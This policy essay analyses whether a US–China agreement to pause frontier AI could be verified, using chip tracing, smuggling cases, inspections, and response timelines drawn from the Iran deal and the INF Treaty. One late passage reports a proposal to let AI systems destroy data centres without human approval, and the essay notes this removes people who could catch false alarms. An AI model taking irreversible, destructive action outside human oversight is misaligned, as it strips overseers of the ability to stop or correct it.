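Investigators can also look for the building by tracing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which relies on public sources, covers sites with only 15% of the total.

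A million chips is about 5% of the total, more than three times the 1.5% that the AI Futures Project expects to remain undetected under Plan A. Many of the unaccounted chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and governments could demand records that researchers using public sources never see. But nobody has yet shown that a search with those powers would reduce the unaccounted share to 1.5%.

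Sales records also name the buyer but don't always show who controls it. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese ownership.

New chips are much easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a declared site, they would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten still think this search is the part of verification most likely to fail as the computing power needed for a breach falls.

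Inspections can establish what a suspicious building contains, but only if somebody first suspects the building and is willing to request an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that no member has ever used this right. An unused inspection right may still deter cheating, but it doesn't raise the detection rate.

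Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects, but this is an informal judgement without an estimated detection rate. One model for rewarding informants is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for informants' families, which might matter more than money to someone exposing a state's secret project.

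The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know about the project. If each staff member has a 0.1% chance a month of informing the other side (again illustrative), a project with 500 people has a 39% chance of exposure each month, and one with 50 has a 5% chance. During takeoff, AI systems would replace many of the people who might talk. Scher notes that once AI is capable enough at AI research, a covert project needs only computing power. Whistleblowers could therefore become less useful at a time when faster progress makes early warning more valuable.

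Intelligence agencies have looked for secret weapons programmes before, and arms control treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of monitoring. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find than those programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. But perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so agencies would have a limited number to follow for as long as people do the research.

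### How long chip smuggling went unnoticed

Chip smuggling has tested some of these channels. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI computing power and more than the hidden project has in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

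Outsiders learned about the smuggling fairly early. In late 2023, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the volume was still low but expected it to grow. By the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* had each found at least 70 sellers offering restricted chips in China.

Particular schemes took longer to expose. In the largest case so far, prosecutors allege that three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company in 2024 and 2025, and that many of the servers went on to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, at least $510 million of them reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

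Suspicions arose well before the charges. Supermicro's compliance staff held shipments and began audits as the orders grew, and the Commerce Department arranged its own check in December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The charges became public in March 2026, ten months after the spring shipments and about two years after the purchases began. The allegations remain unproven, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself.

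Public charges are a late sign of detection, because officials may know of a scheme long before they announce it. The Yeshiva World's *CHIP SMUGGLING PROBE* (2026) reports that the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed in 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed, Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024. The Singapore company was founded in 2023, so officials suspected it within two years and publicly confirmed the investigation about two years later. If they had credible evidence in 2024, detection time ended then. New cases also keep appearing, and the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced another arrest on 1 October.

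Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, with a range of 10 to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody can count undetected smuggling. These shares can be converted into rough monthly rates. If the smuggling was spread evenly over 2024 and 2025, there had been an average of sixteen months to detect each chip by the time Epoch AI published its estimate in late April 2026.

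| Share of diverted compute detected | Implied chance of detection each month | Time to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 29 years |
| 25% | 1.8% | 11 years |
| 80% | 10% | 2 years |

Even the highest of these rates is well below a 90% chance of detection within a year. But the rates cover only what became publicly known about individual batches of chips, and a covert project that used many batches could be exposed through any one of them. American investigators also had far less access in China than an agreement might give them.

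Smuggling was also easier to see than a state project would be. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertised and reporters could call them. A secret government project would have no reason to advertise. The smuggling record is of little use for estimating how soon China would notice an American breach, since an American project could use chips that American companies had bought legally.

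### A software advance inside a declared site

A discovery may leave even less trace than a hidden data centre. Researchers at a declared site, using chips that inspectors have already counted, could find a prohibited way of training AI without building, buying or moving anything. Scher, who also co-wrote a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, examined 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify limits on AI research.

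The early experiments are close to undetectable. Scher cites an analysis of the new algorithms used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Their developers had worked out about half of these algorithms with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. They have less than a thousandth of the capacity of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

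Inspectors would have a better chance of spotting a new method later, when a developer tests it on many chips. Developers have to do this before relying on a method, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. Under an agreement, most large clusters would be declared. In Scher's most useful checks for declared companies and chips, inspectors therefore look for new methods when somebody tries to use them.

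| Check | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review of code and experiment logs | Prohibited methods in a company's software | Inspectors have to be sure that they are seeing all of the code |
| Review of training runs on declared chips | The first large-scale use of a new method | It misses training on undeclared chips |
| Automated monitoring of what AI models read and write | AI systems doing prohibited research | It has to cover nearly all the relevant chips |
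| Review of training data | Prohibited improvements to the data | The technique needs more research, and the rules would be hard to define |
| Independent tests of finished models | An unexplained jump in capability | The model already exists, and the test can't prove a cause |

The weakness in checking data matters especially because data contributed more than model design did to the recent gains Patel and Han measured in small models.

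Human auditors could work alongside the automated checks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests something similar for AI companies. Scher also expects that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though this estimate is speculative. A criminal ban would do much less to stop a project run by the government meant to enforce it.

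Many of the technical checks do not exist yet in a form that rival governments could trust. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start quickly, but Scher thinks that most ways of verifying how chips are used need significant research first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic, concluding that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special monitoring hardware. Alexander's summary of Plan A allows one to two years for similar technology (Astral Codex Ten). An agreement that began sooner would have to rely more on auditors, interviews and informants.

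A constant monthly rate is a poor model of this kind of breach. Suppose a team spends six months on small experiments with no chance of detection, then starts large-scale training on declared chips, where the chance is 54% a month. The other side would need nine months from the start of the breach to have a 90% chance of noticing, compared with three if the 54% rate applied throughout. If the team also used hidden chips for the large runs, the chance might never get that high. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem, because both experiments and AI-driven research could run there unmonitored.

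### Before and after the weights are copied

An alert is most useful while a prohibited model is still in training, because shutting down the chips at that point stops the model from improving. Once training ends, copying the weights is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer the two-terabyte model in the earlier example out of the building in under half an hour. Even a partly trained model is worth copying, so stopping a run near its end achieves less than stopping it near the beginning.

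Monitoring that seems good over a year may be too slow to catch a single training run. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 58 days. With a 17.5% chance of detection each month, the other side would notice before the run ended only about 31% of the time. With a 54% monthly chance, that rises to about 77%.

Some checks can detect a breach only after it has happened. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand and examine the original data. The scheme is meant to make it infeasible to smuggle out the results of secret work through the monitored cables. The prospect of an audit might deter a cheater, but an audit could not recover a model that had already been copied. Plan A's very slow outside connections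 would at least give monitors time to notice the copying.

Once somebody has copied the weights, the other side also has to look for places where the copy is running. Such a site could be too small for satellites to pick out, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Rapid research would still need a great many chips to run enough copies, and those chips might give the project away. But shutting down the data centre that trained the model would no longer be enough to stop the breach.

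## Working out how long a response would take

After receiving an alert, a government has to confirm it, attribute the breach to a particular government, decide how to respond, carry out the response and wait for it to work. Response time is the total time these five stages take, less any time saved by doing some of them at once. Nobody has had to respond to a breach of an AI agreement, but two nuclear agreements show how long the stages can take. The 2015 Iran deal set time limits for several of them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States took eleven years to deal with one suspected breach.

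### Time limits in the Iran deal

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) contains the full text of the Iran deal. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at an undeclared site, it first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran for clarification, a step with no deadline. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to settle the question. If they failed, the Joint Commission, made up of all the parties, had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it. A dispute over access could therefore last 24 days from the written request.

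The commission needed the votes of only five of its eight members to decide, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. In an agreement between the United States and China alone, any vote on a disputed inspection would end in a tie, unless they had appointed a neutral third party beforehand.

A party that accused another of breaking the deal had to use a second procedure. The commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint, and foreign ministers had another 15. The commission then had up to five days to consider the opinion of a three-person advisory board. After that, the accuser could notify the Security Council. Thirty days later, the UN's earlier sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's supporters on the Council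 could not stop the sanctions from returning. The same arrangement could work against the United States or China, even though both have vetoes, if they accepted it in advance.

Taken one after another, these limits add up to 24 + 35 + 30 = 89 days. Running the access dispute alongside the complaint would cut the total to 65 days. A hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days, which is shorter than either total.

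In practice, restoring the sanctions took about six years. The *E3 joint statement on Iran* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025) gives Britain, France and Germany's account. Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019. The three governments began the complaints procedure in January 2020 and held months of talks in 2020 and 2021, and Iran rejected two offers in 2022. They did not notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule on 27 September. Two days later, Britain announced measures against more than 70 further Iranian targets, according to *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (UK government, 2025). By then Iran had 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, and its highly enriched uranium was ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

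Everyone knew that Iran was over the limits, so slow detection does not explain this delay. The three governments wanted a negotiated solution. Iran had also warned that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments, so restoring them risked losing what remained of the deal. The governments acted seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire, when they would have lost the power to restore the sanctions.

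### Eleven years over one missile

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet, later Russian, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Some early dates come from Arms Control Today, which drew on *New York Times* reporting.

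| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States notices suspicious Russian activity | |
| End of 2011 | US officials conclude that it is a compliance concern | About 3 years |
| May 2013 | The United States first raises it with Russia | 17 months |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia | 14 months |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | 29 months |
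| December 2017 | The United States announces diplomatic, military and economic measures | 12 months |
| October 2018 | President Trump announces withdrawal | 10 months |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends | 9 months |

Russia had arranged its tests to make the breach hard to confirm, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty let a country test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if they were intended for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the same missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range. An AI developer could try something similar by splitting prohibited training into several runs that each stay below the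 compute threshold.

Russia also denied the breach for years and asked for more information to find out how the United States had detected it. It admitted the missile existed only after Washington published its Russian designation. An accuser has to choose how much evidence to release, because details that might persuade allies may also show the cheater which sources to cut off.

Leaving the treaty added more delay, because the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply in December 2018 and then six months' notice (CSIS, *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations*, 2019). The United States also had no comparable missile ready. Congress had used the defence act for 2018 to tell the Pentagon to start developing one, but in 2019 the Pentagon was still requesting nearly $100 million to develop three new systems, according to the Arms Control Association (2019). The association's *U.S. Withdraws from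 INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) reported that American tests were due to begin in the month the treaty ended. Russia had deployed its missile more than two and a half years before the treaty ended, so the response failed the warning-time condition despite eight years of warning.

### Would an AI case be faster or slower?

Governments would probably move faster if they believed a breach could succeed within months. A Russian cruise missile would not have left the United States permanently behind, so Washington could keep talking. Some responses to an AI breach also need little preparation, because a company can switch its chips back to research without building anything. The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could save time in the first exchanges after an alert.

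Other features of AI would also slow a response. Whether a training method breaks an agreement may be a matter of judgement, whereas radar can measure how far a missile flies. The suspect would also hold most of the evidence, and *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computations without cooperation. It could also be harder to identify who was responsible. The missile was clearly Russia's, but investigators who found a secret data centre might not know whether a government, a company or a smuggling ring controlled it.

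This table gives a range for each stage. The long cases are the times governments actually took, and the short ones are treaty limits or assumptions. For the INF Treaty, attribution covers the time before the United States was willing to accuse Russia publicly.

| Stage | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alert | 24 days (Iran deal's limit for disputed access) | 3 years (INF) |
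| Attribute it | Same day, at a declared site (assumed) | 2.5 years (INF) |
| Decide | 35 days (Iran deal's complaints procedure) | 6 years (sanctions on Iran) |
| Act | 30 days (automatic return of UN sanctions) | 9 months (INF withdrawal) |
| Wait for the action to work | Hours, for a shutdown of chips (assumed) | 9 years (from the first UN sanctions on Iran in 2006 to the 2015 deal) |

The long cases come from different disputes, so their durations should not be added together as a forecast. But they suggest that political decisions can take far longer than the formal procedures around them, and that a treaty deadline for inspections would not by itself produce a fast response.

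### Why half the alarms could be false

Suppose that 5% of rivals are cheating, and that a test catches 90% of cheats but also flags 5% of the innocent. All three figures are illustrative. Out of 1,000 rivals, 50 are cheating, and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the 950 innocent rivals, or 47.5 on average. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

45 ÷ (45 + 47.5) = 49%.

An agreement between two countries involves only one rival, so the 5% becomes the estimated probability, before the test, that this rival is cheating. The result depends heavily on that estimate and on how often the test flags a country that isn't cheating.

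| Chance of cheating before the test | Alarm is right if the test flags 5% of the innocent | Alarm is right if it flags 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |

The better an agreement deters cheating, the larger the share of alarms that will be false. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If inspectors ran the 5% test every month and the errors were independent, an innocent country would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. After several false alarms, officials might stop taking them seriously, which would delay their response to a real one.

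A second, independent test of the same quality would again flag 40.5 of the 45 cheats but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 innocent rivals, so two alarms in a row would be right 94% of the time. But requiring both alarms would let more cheats through, because only 81% of all cheats would set off both.

Two real tests may also give the same false alarms. For example, a large cryptocurrency mine could look like a secret data centre in both satellite images and electricity records. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms in a row would be right only 63% of the time. Inspecting the building from inside would be a better check than taking another satellite image.

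### How long to wait for certainty

How sure a government needs to be depends on the harm it would do by acting on a false alarm. Let k be that harm divided by the harm of ignoring a real breach, and assume that the response would work. Acting is then the better choice if the chance that the alarm is right exceeds

k ÷ (1 + k).

If a mistaken request for an inspection does a twentieth as much harm as a missed breach, a 5% chance of a breach is enough to justify the request. If a mistaken military strike does nine times as much harm as a missed breach, the government should be at least 90% sure of a breach before striking. A single alarm that is right 49% of the time would easily justify the inspection but not the strike.

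Waiting for a second test uses up warning time. In the opening example, officials could spend up to three months checking, but they would have no time to check if AI progress were 1.5 times as fast. Waiting is even riskier if progress accelerates during the breach.

A government could save time by taking easy, reversible steps at the first alarm, such as requesting an inspection, briefing its allies and preparing penalties. It could leave anything irreversible until it had better evidence. This approach works only if the other side can tell preparation from attack. An innocent country that saw its rival getting ready to restart prohibited research might conclude that the rival was planning a breakout, and start preparing its own.

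A cheater can also exploit a government's wish for certainty by offering partial access, proposing talks or giving explanations that take weeks to check. A fixed deadline for clarification, which the Iran deal lacked, would limit this tactic.

### Comparing the responses

The times in this table come from the Iran deal where they can, and the others are assumptions.

| Response | Time to start | Time to work | Harm if the alarm is false |
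|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Up to 24 days | Provides evidence but does not stop the breach | Small |
| Economic penalties | About 30 days if automatic | Probably years | Lost trade and possible retaliation |
| Resuming one's own programme | Days to weeks | Months, or never | Probably ends the agreement |
| Agreed shutdown of chips | Hours to days | Immediate on the chips it covers | Interrupted services |
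| Sabotage or force | Days if prepared, otherwise months or more | Immediate if it hits the right target | Possibly war |

**Challenge inspections** are the safest way to confirm an alarm, but a 24-day delay works better for uranium than for software. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find long after a clean-up, whereas a developer can delete training records and copy a model elsewhere in an afternoon. Chips, cooling equipment and power supplies are harder to remove, so inspectors who arrive late might still be able to prove that a secret data centre existed, but not what it had trained.

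**Economic penalties** work slowly because they change a government's incentives and leave its AI project running. Cutting off chip supplies would stop a covert project from growing, but the chips it already had could keep working for years. Under the Iran deal, restored UN sanctions did not apply to contracts signed before they returned. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would let a cheater sign long-term equipment contracts before starting its breach. Penalties are probably more useful for deterring a breach than for stopping one.

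**Resuming one's own programme** helps a side that is behind only if it can still catch up. If both sides improve at steady rates, measured in doublings per month, the time needed to catch up is

gap in doublings ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace).

Suppose the cheater's software doubles every two months and the responder's doubles every month, so the gap closes by half a doubling a month. The responder needs six months to catch up if the cheater is three doublings ahead, and a year if the cheater is six ahead. If the cheater's advantage becomes irreversible after nine months, the response works in the first case and fails in the second, even though the responder's software improves twice as fast as the cheater's in both.

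If the leader and the follower both progress at a steady pace, the follower catches up only if it is faster. If progress is accelerating, a follower with the same number of chips as the leader falls further behind, at least until both approach the limits of software improvement.

Resuming research is therefore a strong response for a side with many more chips than the cheater. Under the chip shares used earlier, the United States could put about a hundred times as many chips into research as a covert Chinese project with 1.5 million chips. China would have only a tenth of the American total in an open race, so restarting its research might do little to stop an American breakout. For either side, resuming would probably end the agreement and its inspections just when information about the other side was most valuable.

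**An agreed shutdown of chips** would be much faster, and officials could reverse it if the alarm proved false. Both countries would have to accept in advance a mechanism that could stop the chips in declared data centres. It would not reach a covert project's chips, and a state openly repudiating the agreement would try to disable it. Each government would also worry that the other might use the mechanism to cripple its economy. The technology is another obstacle. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates agreements on detecting and responding to computing emergencies as unverifiable today, and only as "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort.

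### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any rival that bids for AI dominance, and that the threat of sabotage can deter rivals from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then attack power or cooling systems with cyberweapons, and bomb data centres only if the other methods failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think states could also use the threat to demand inspections, which would help them spare data centres that only serve ordinary customers.

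If hackers already had access to a project, sabotage could begin much sooner than sanctions could take effect. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps to hide secret sabotage but may also leave the attacker unsure whether it worked. The attacker would then have to keep monitoring the project.

The main objection is that a state cannot sabotage a project in time if it cannot observe the project's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that a state could observe that progress. Counts of chips and data centres may reveal little about better algorithms, a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it, the work may be spread over many laboratories, and the spying itself may provoke the other side. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American policymakers, even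 though DeepSeek was not a secret military project. The United States might also wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence when it was stockpiling chips for a national cloud service.

This objection is strong for hidden sites but weaker for declared ones, where inspectors could supply much of the missing information. The evidence supports easy detection by satellite only for large facilities that nobody has tried to hide, although Hendrycks and colleagues make the claim about undeclared data centres in general. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into one year. At that pace, if a state took three months to find a project and confirm what it was doing, its rival would make two and a half years of progress in that time.

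## Adding up the warning each side needs

Under the warning-time condition, the time left for detection is breakout time minus response time. Breakout time is the required progress divided by the pace of progress.

This illustration assumes that an advantage becomes irreversible once a cheater has made the equivalent of three years of progress at today's pace while the other side stands still. It also assumes that an effective response takes four months, which is a month longer than the Iran deal's time limits combined but far less time than governments have taken in practice. The table applies these figures to three constant speeds of progress, which are also illustrative.

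| Pace of progress during the breach | Breakout time | Time left for detection | Monthly chance of detection needed to catch 90% of breaches in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 36 months | 32 months | 7% |
| 3 times as fast | 12 months | 8 months | 25% |
| 10 times as fast | 3.6 months | Less than zero | No rate is high enough |

At ten times today's pace, even an alert on the first day would come about twelve days too late. In the slowest case, the other side would still notice fewer than half of all breaches within 32 months at a detection rate of about 1.8% a month, which is the rate implied by Epoch AI's central estimate for chip smuggling.

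In Forethought's simulations of fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that progress is at least as fast as in the middle row, and about a 20% chance that it is at least as fast as in the bottom row.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each entry is the number of months left for detection, and a negative number means even immediate detection would be too late.

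| Change to the example | Today's pace | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 8 | −0.4 |
| The advantage is irreversible after 1.5 years of progress | 14 | 2 | −2.2 |
| The advantage is irreversible after 6 years of progress | 68 | 20 | 3.2 |
| A response takes 2 months | 34 | 10 | 1.6 |
| A response takes 8 months | 28 | 4 | −4.4 |
| The cheater has a tenth of the chips and is half as fast | 68 | 20 | 3.2 |
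| The cheater has a tenth of the chips and is a sixth as fast | 212 | 68 | 17.6 |

The cheater's share of computing power can matter most, but its effect is the least certain. The last two rows describe the same shortage of chips, but one uses Forethought's assumption about parallel work and the other uses the AI Futures Project's estimate for takeoff. At three times today's pace, they differ by four years. Better evidence on how well researchers can manage with few chips would narrow the answer more than any plausible change in response time.

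The choice of endpoint comes next, since halving the required progress has the same effect on breakout time as doubling the pace.

At today's pace, response time hardly matters, because responding two months faster only adds two months to the 32 available for detection. At ten times that pace, the same two months make timely detection barely possible instead of impossible. But even an instant response would leave only 3.6 months for detection, so it cannot make up for monitoring that takes half a year.

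### What China needs and what the United States needs

Suppose that breakout now means getting three years of progress ahead of the other side, measured at today's pace. If an agreement froze both countries where they stand, the United States would already be six months ahead, so it would need another 30 months of progress to break out, while China would need 42.

Suppose also that the leading American company, with 20 million H100-equivalents, would progress at three times today's pace. Projects with more chips would progress faster than those with fewer. The table uses the chip stocks from the earlier examples and shows breakout time under both estimates of how much chips matter.

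| Breach | H100-equivalents | Breakout time if chips matter less (Forethought) | Breakout time if chips matter more (AI Futures Project) | Left after a 4-month response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American open repudiation | 160 million | 5.4 months | 2 months | 1.4 months to −2 months |
| Chinese open repudiation | 16 million | 15 months | 17 months | 11 to 13 months |
| American covert project | 1.5 million | 22 months | 6 years | 18 months to 6 years |
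| Chinese covert project | 1.5 million | 30 months | 9 years | 26 months to 8 years |

China has the least time if the United States openly repudiates the agreement. Better detection would not help much, because the breach would be public. China would need a response prepared beforehand. It would not have to confirm or attribute the breach, so if it could cut its response time to one month, it would have one to four months to spare.

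Each side would also need a response worth carrying out, and restarting its own research would probably not be enough. Plan A relies instead on mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its in Canada, where each could destroy the other's. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running.

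Forethought's Tom Davidson doubts that China would destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement. China would expect to lose its own in return. Both countries could keep their pre-agreement chips in storage, so the exchange would raise the American advantage in chips from about 2:1 to 10:1. The United States might also have copied its new models out before the attack. China could therefore be better off joining the race than punishing the United States for starting it.

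Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would shorten the response but also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan warns that a government could also use the mechanism in an unrelated quarrel. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, destroying everyone's chips might leave China better off.

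**The United States** would have nearly a year to detect and confirm an open Chinese repudiation, far more than it would need. A hidden Chinese project is the harder problem because, although slower, it might go unnoticed for years. In the less favourable case, American monitoring would need about an 8% chance of detecting a project each month to catch nine in ten within 26 months, more than four times the central estimate of the monthly rate for detecting smuggling.

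The AI Futures Project's team is fairly optimistic about this case. A member of the team wrote in a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. Using its model, the team estimates about a 10% chance that such a project would reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, undetected, before 2040. The commenter also put the chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by then at about 50%. On those figures, a breakdown of the deal is a bigger danger to the United States than a successful covert project.

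China would also have to look for hidden American projects, and it would have less time to find them because those projects would start from better models. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. This omission matters because the government responsible for enforcement might itself be cheating.

### If the lead is narrow or reversed

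In this example, chips matter more than a lead in models. If the two countries had equally good models, an open repudiation would take the United States 2.4 to 6.4 months and China 13 to 14 months. If China were six months ahead but still had a tenth of the American chips, it would take 11 to 12 months, and the United States would still be much faster. The two countries would swap positions only if China also gained the larger stock of chips. The United States would then have the two to five months that China has now.

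The United States' six-month lead has a limited effect partly because the endpoint, a three-year lead, is so far away. To reach it, the United States needs two and a half years of progress and China needs three and a half, or 1.4 times as much. If a one-year lead were enough, the United States would need six months of progress and China eighteen, or three times as much.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, chooses an even closer endpoint, the point at which the follower overtakes the leader. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development, then the follower secretly resumes while the leader stays paused. In the main example, a follower that starts six months behind takes twelve months to overtake the leader. It gets about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes.

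A follower that relied entirely on its own research would not slow down in the same way. If it could keep pace with the leader before the pause, it would catch up in six months. If it also had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Two countries with similar resources would therefore have less time to respond to each other than the gap between their models suggests.

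In Gan's model, both countries also keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, but one that starts after two years needs only 5.7 months, even though neither side's models have improved. An agreement that was safe when both governments signed it could therefore become unsafe even if neither side breaks it.

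Gan then works out how much monitoring would deter the follower, again assuming a constant monthly detection rate. In the example, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start, because a cheater that gets caught ends up in a race that leaves it worse off. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, the two governments can afford to deter cheating only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true for the first 18.9 months of the pause. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but only 10.9 months if a response took two months to start.

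Reliable warning would cost much more than deterrence. The rate needed to catch nine breaches in ten within twelve months is more than three times the highest that either country would pay for in Gan's example. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a breach in that time might find no affordable agreement, while one that settled for deterrence would have to accept a real chance of missing a breach.

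If the two countries have equally capable models, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. The agreement can't start if a lead of six months' progress is enough, but it can last 12.4 months if a decisive lead takes twelve months' progress.

In Gan's model, doubling the length of takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the agreement's last safe date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. But Gan readjusts the model to keep the follower's catch-up time at twelve months in both cases. A faster takeoff would probably shorten that time, so the result does not show that speed is unimportant to warning time. The exact dates also depend on national costs and benefits that Gan chose for illustration.

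### Why a leader might refuse to give warning

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers an agreement weaker than a pause. The United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but both could keep developing AI. Daley thinks this could suit both sides if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if being surprised would hurt them more than secrecy would help them. If a lead could become permanent, the country behind would welcome warning, but the leader would have no incentive to provide it.

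Secrecy is more valuable when progress is faster. A month of concealment is worth one month of progress at today's pace, but ten months of it if progress is ten times faster. A leader that expects a fast takeoff therefore loses the most by revealing what it is doing, just when its rival most needs to know. The rival would get, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning" if it detected a prohibited run only after the developer had copied the model.

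American arguments for staying ahead already follow this reasoning. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China in AI, because the technology could help authoritarian governments repress their citizens and could change the balance of power. Someone who believes the lead is essential and could soon become permanent has little reason to help China notice an American breakout.

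One reply is that no leader can be sure of winning. Its rival may have better unreleased models than the leader thinks, or may copy the leader's discoveries quickly. A country that does not know whether it will be ahead in two years might accept a rule that would protect it if it fell behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leader and a follower that each choose between racing and pausing. The outcome depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm uncontrolled superintelligence would cause, and technological uncertainty. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

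But uncertainty could also make the follower less interested in a deal. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan puts the American lead at about eight months and doubts that China would see this as a threat to its future, since China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China did catch up, because the side falling behind is generally keener on one. When neither side knows who is falling behind, they may agree to exchange warnings, which is relatively easy, long before they agree to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable companies.

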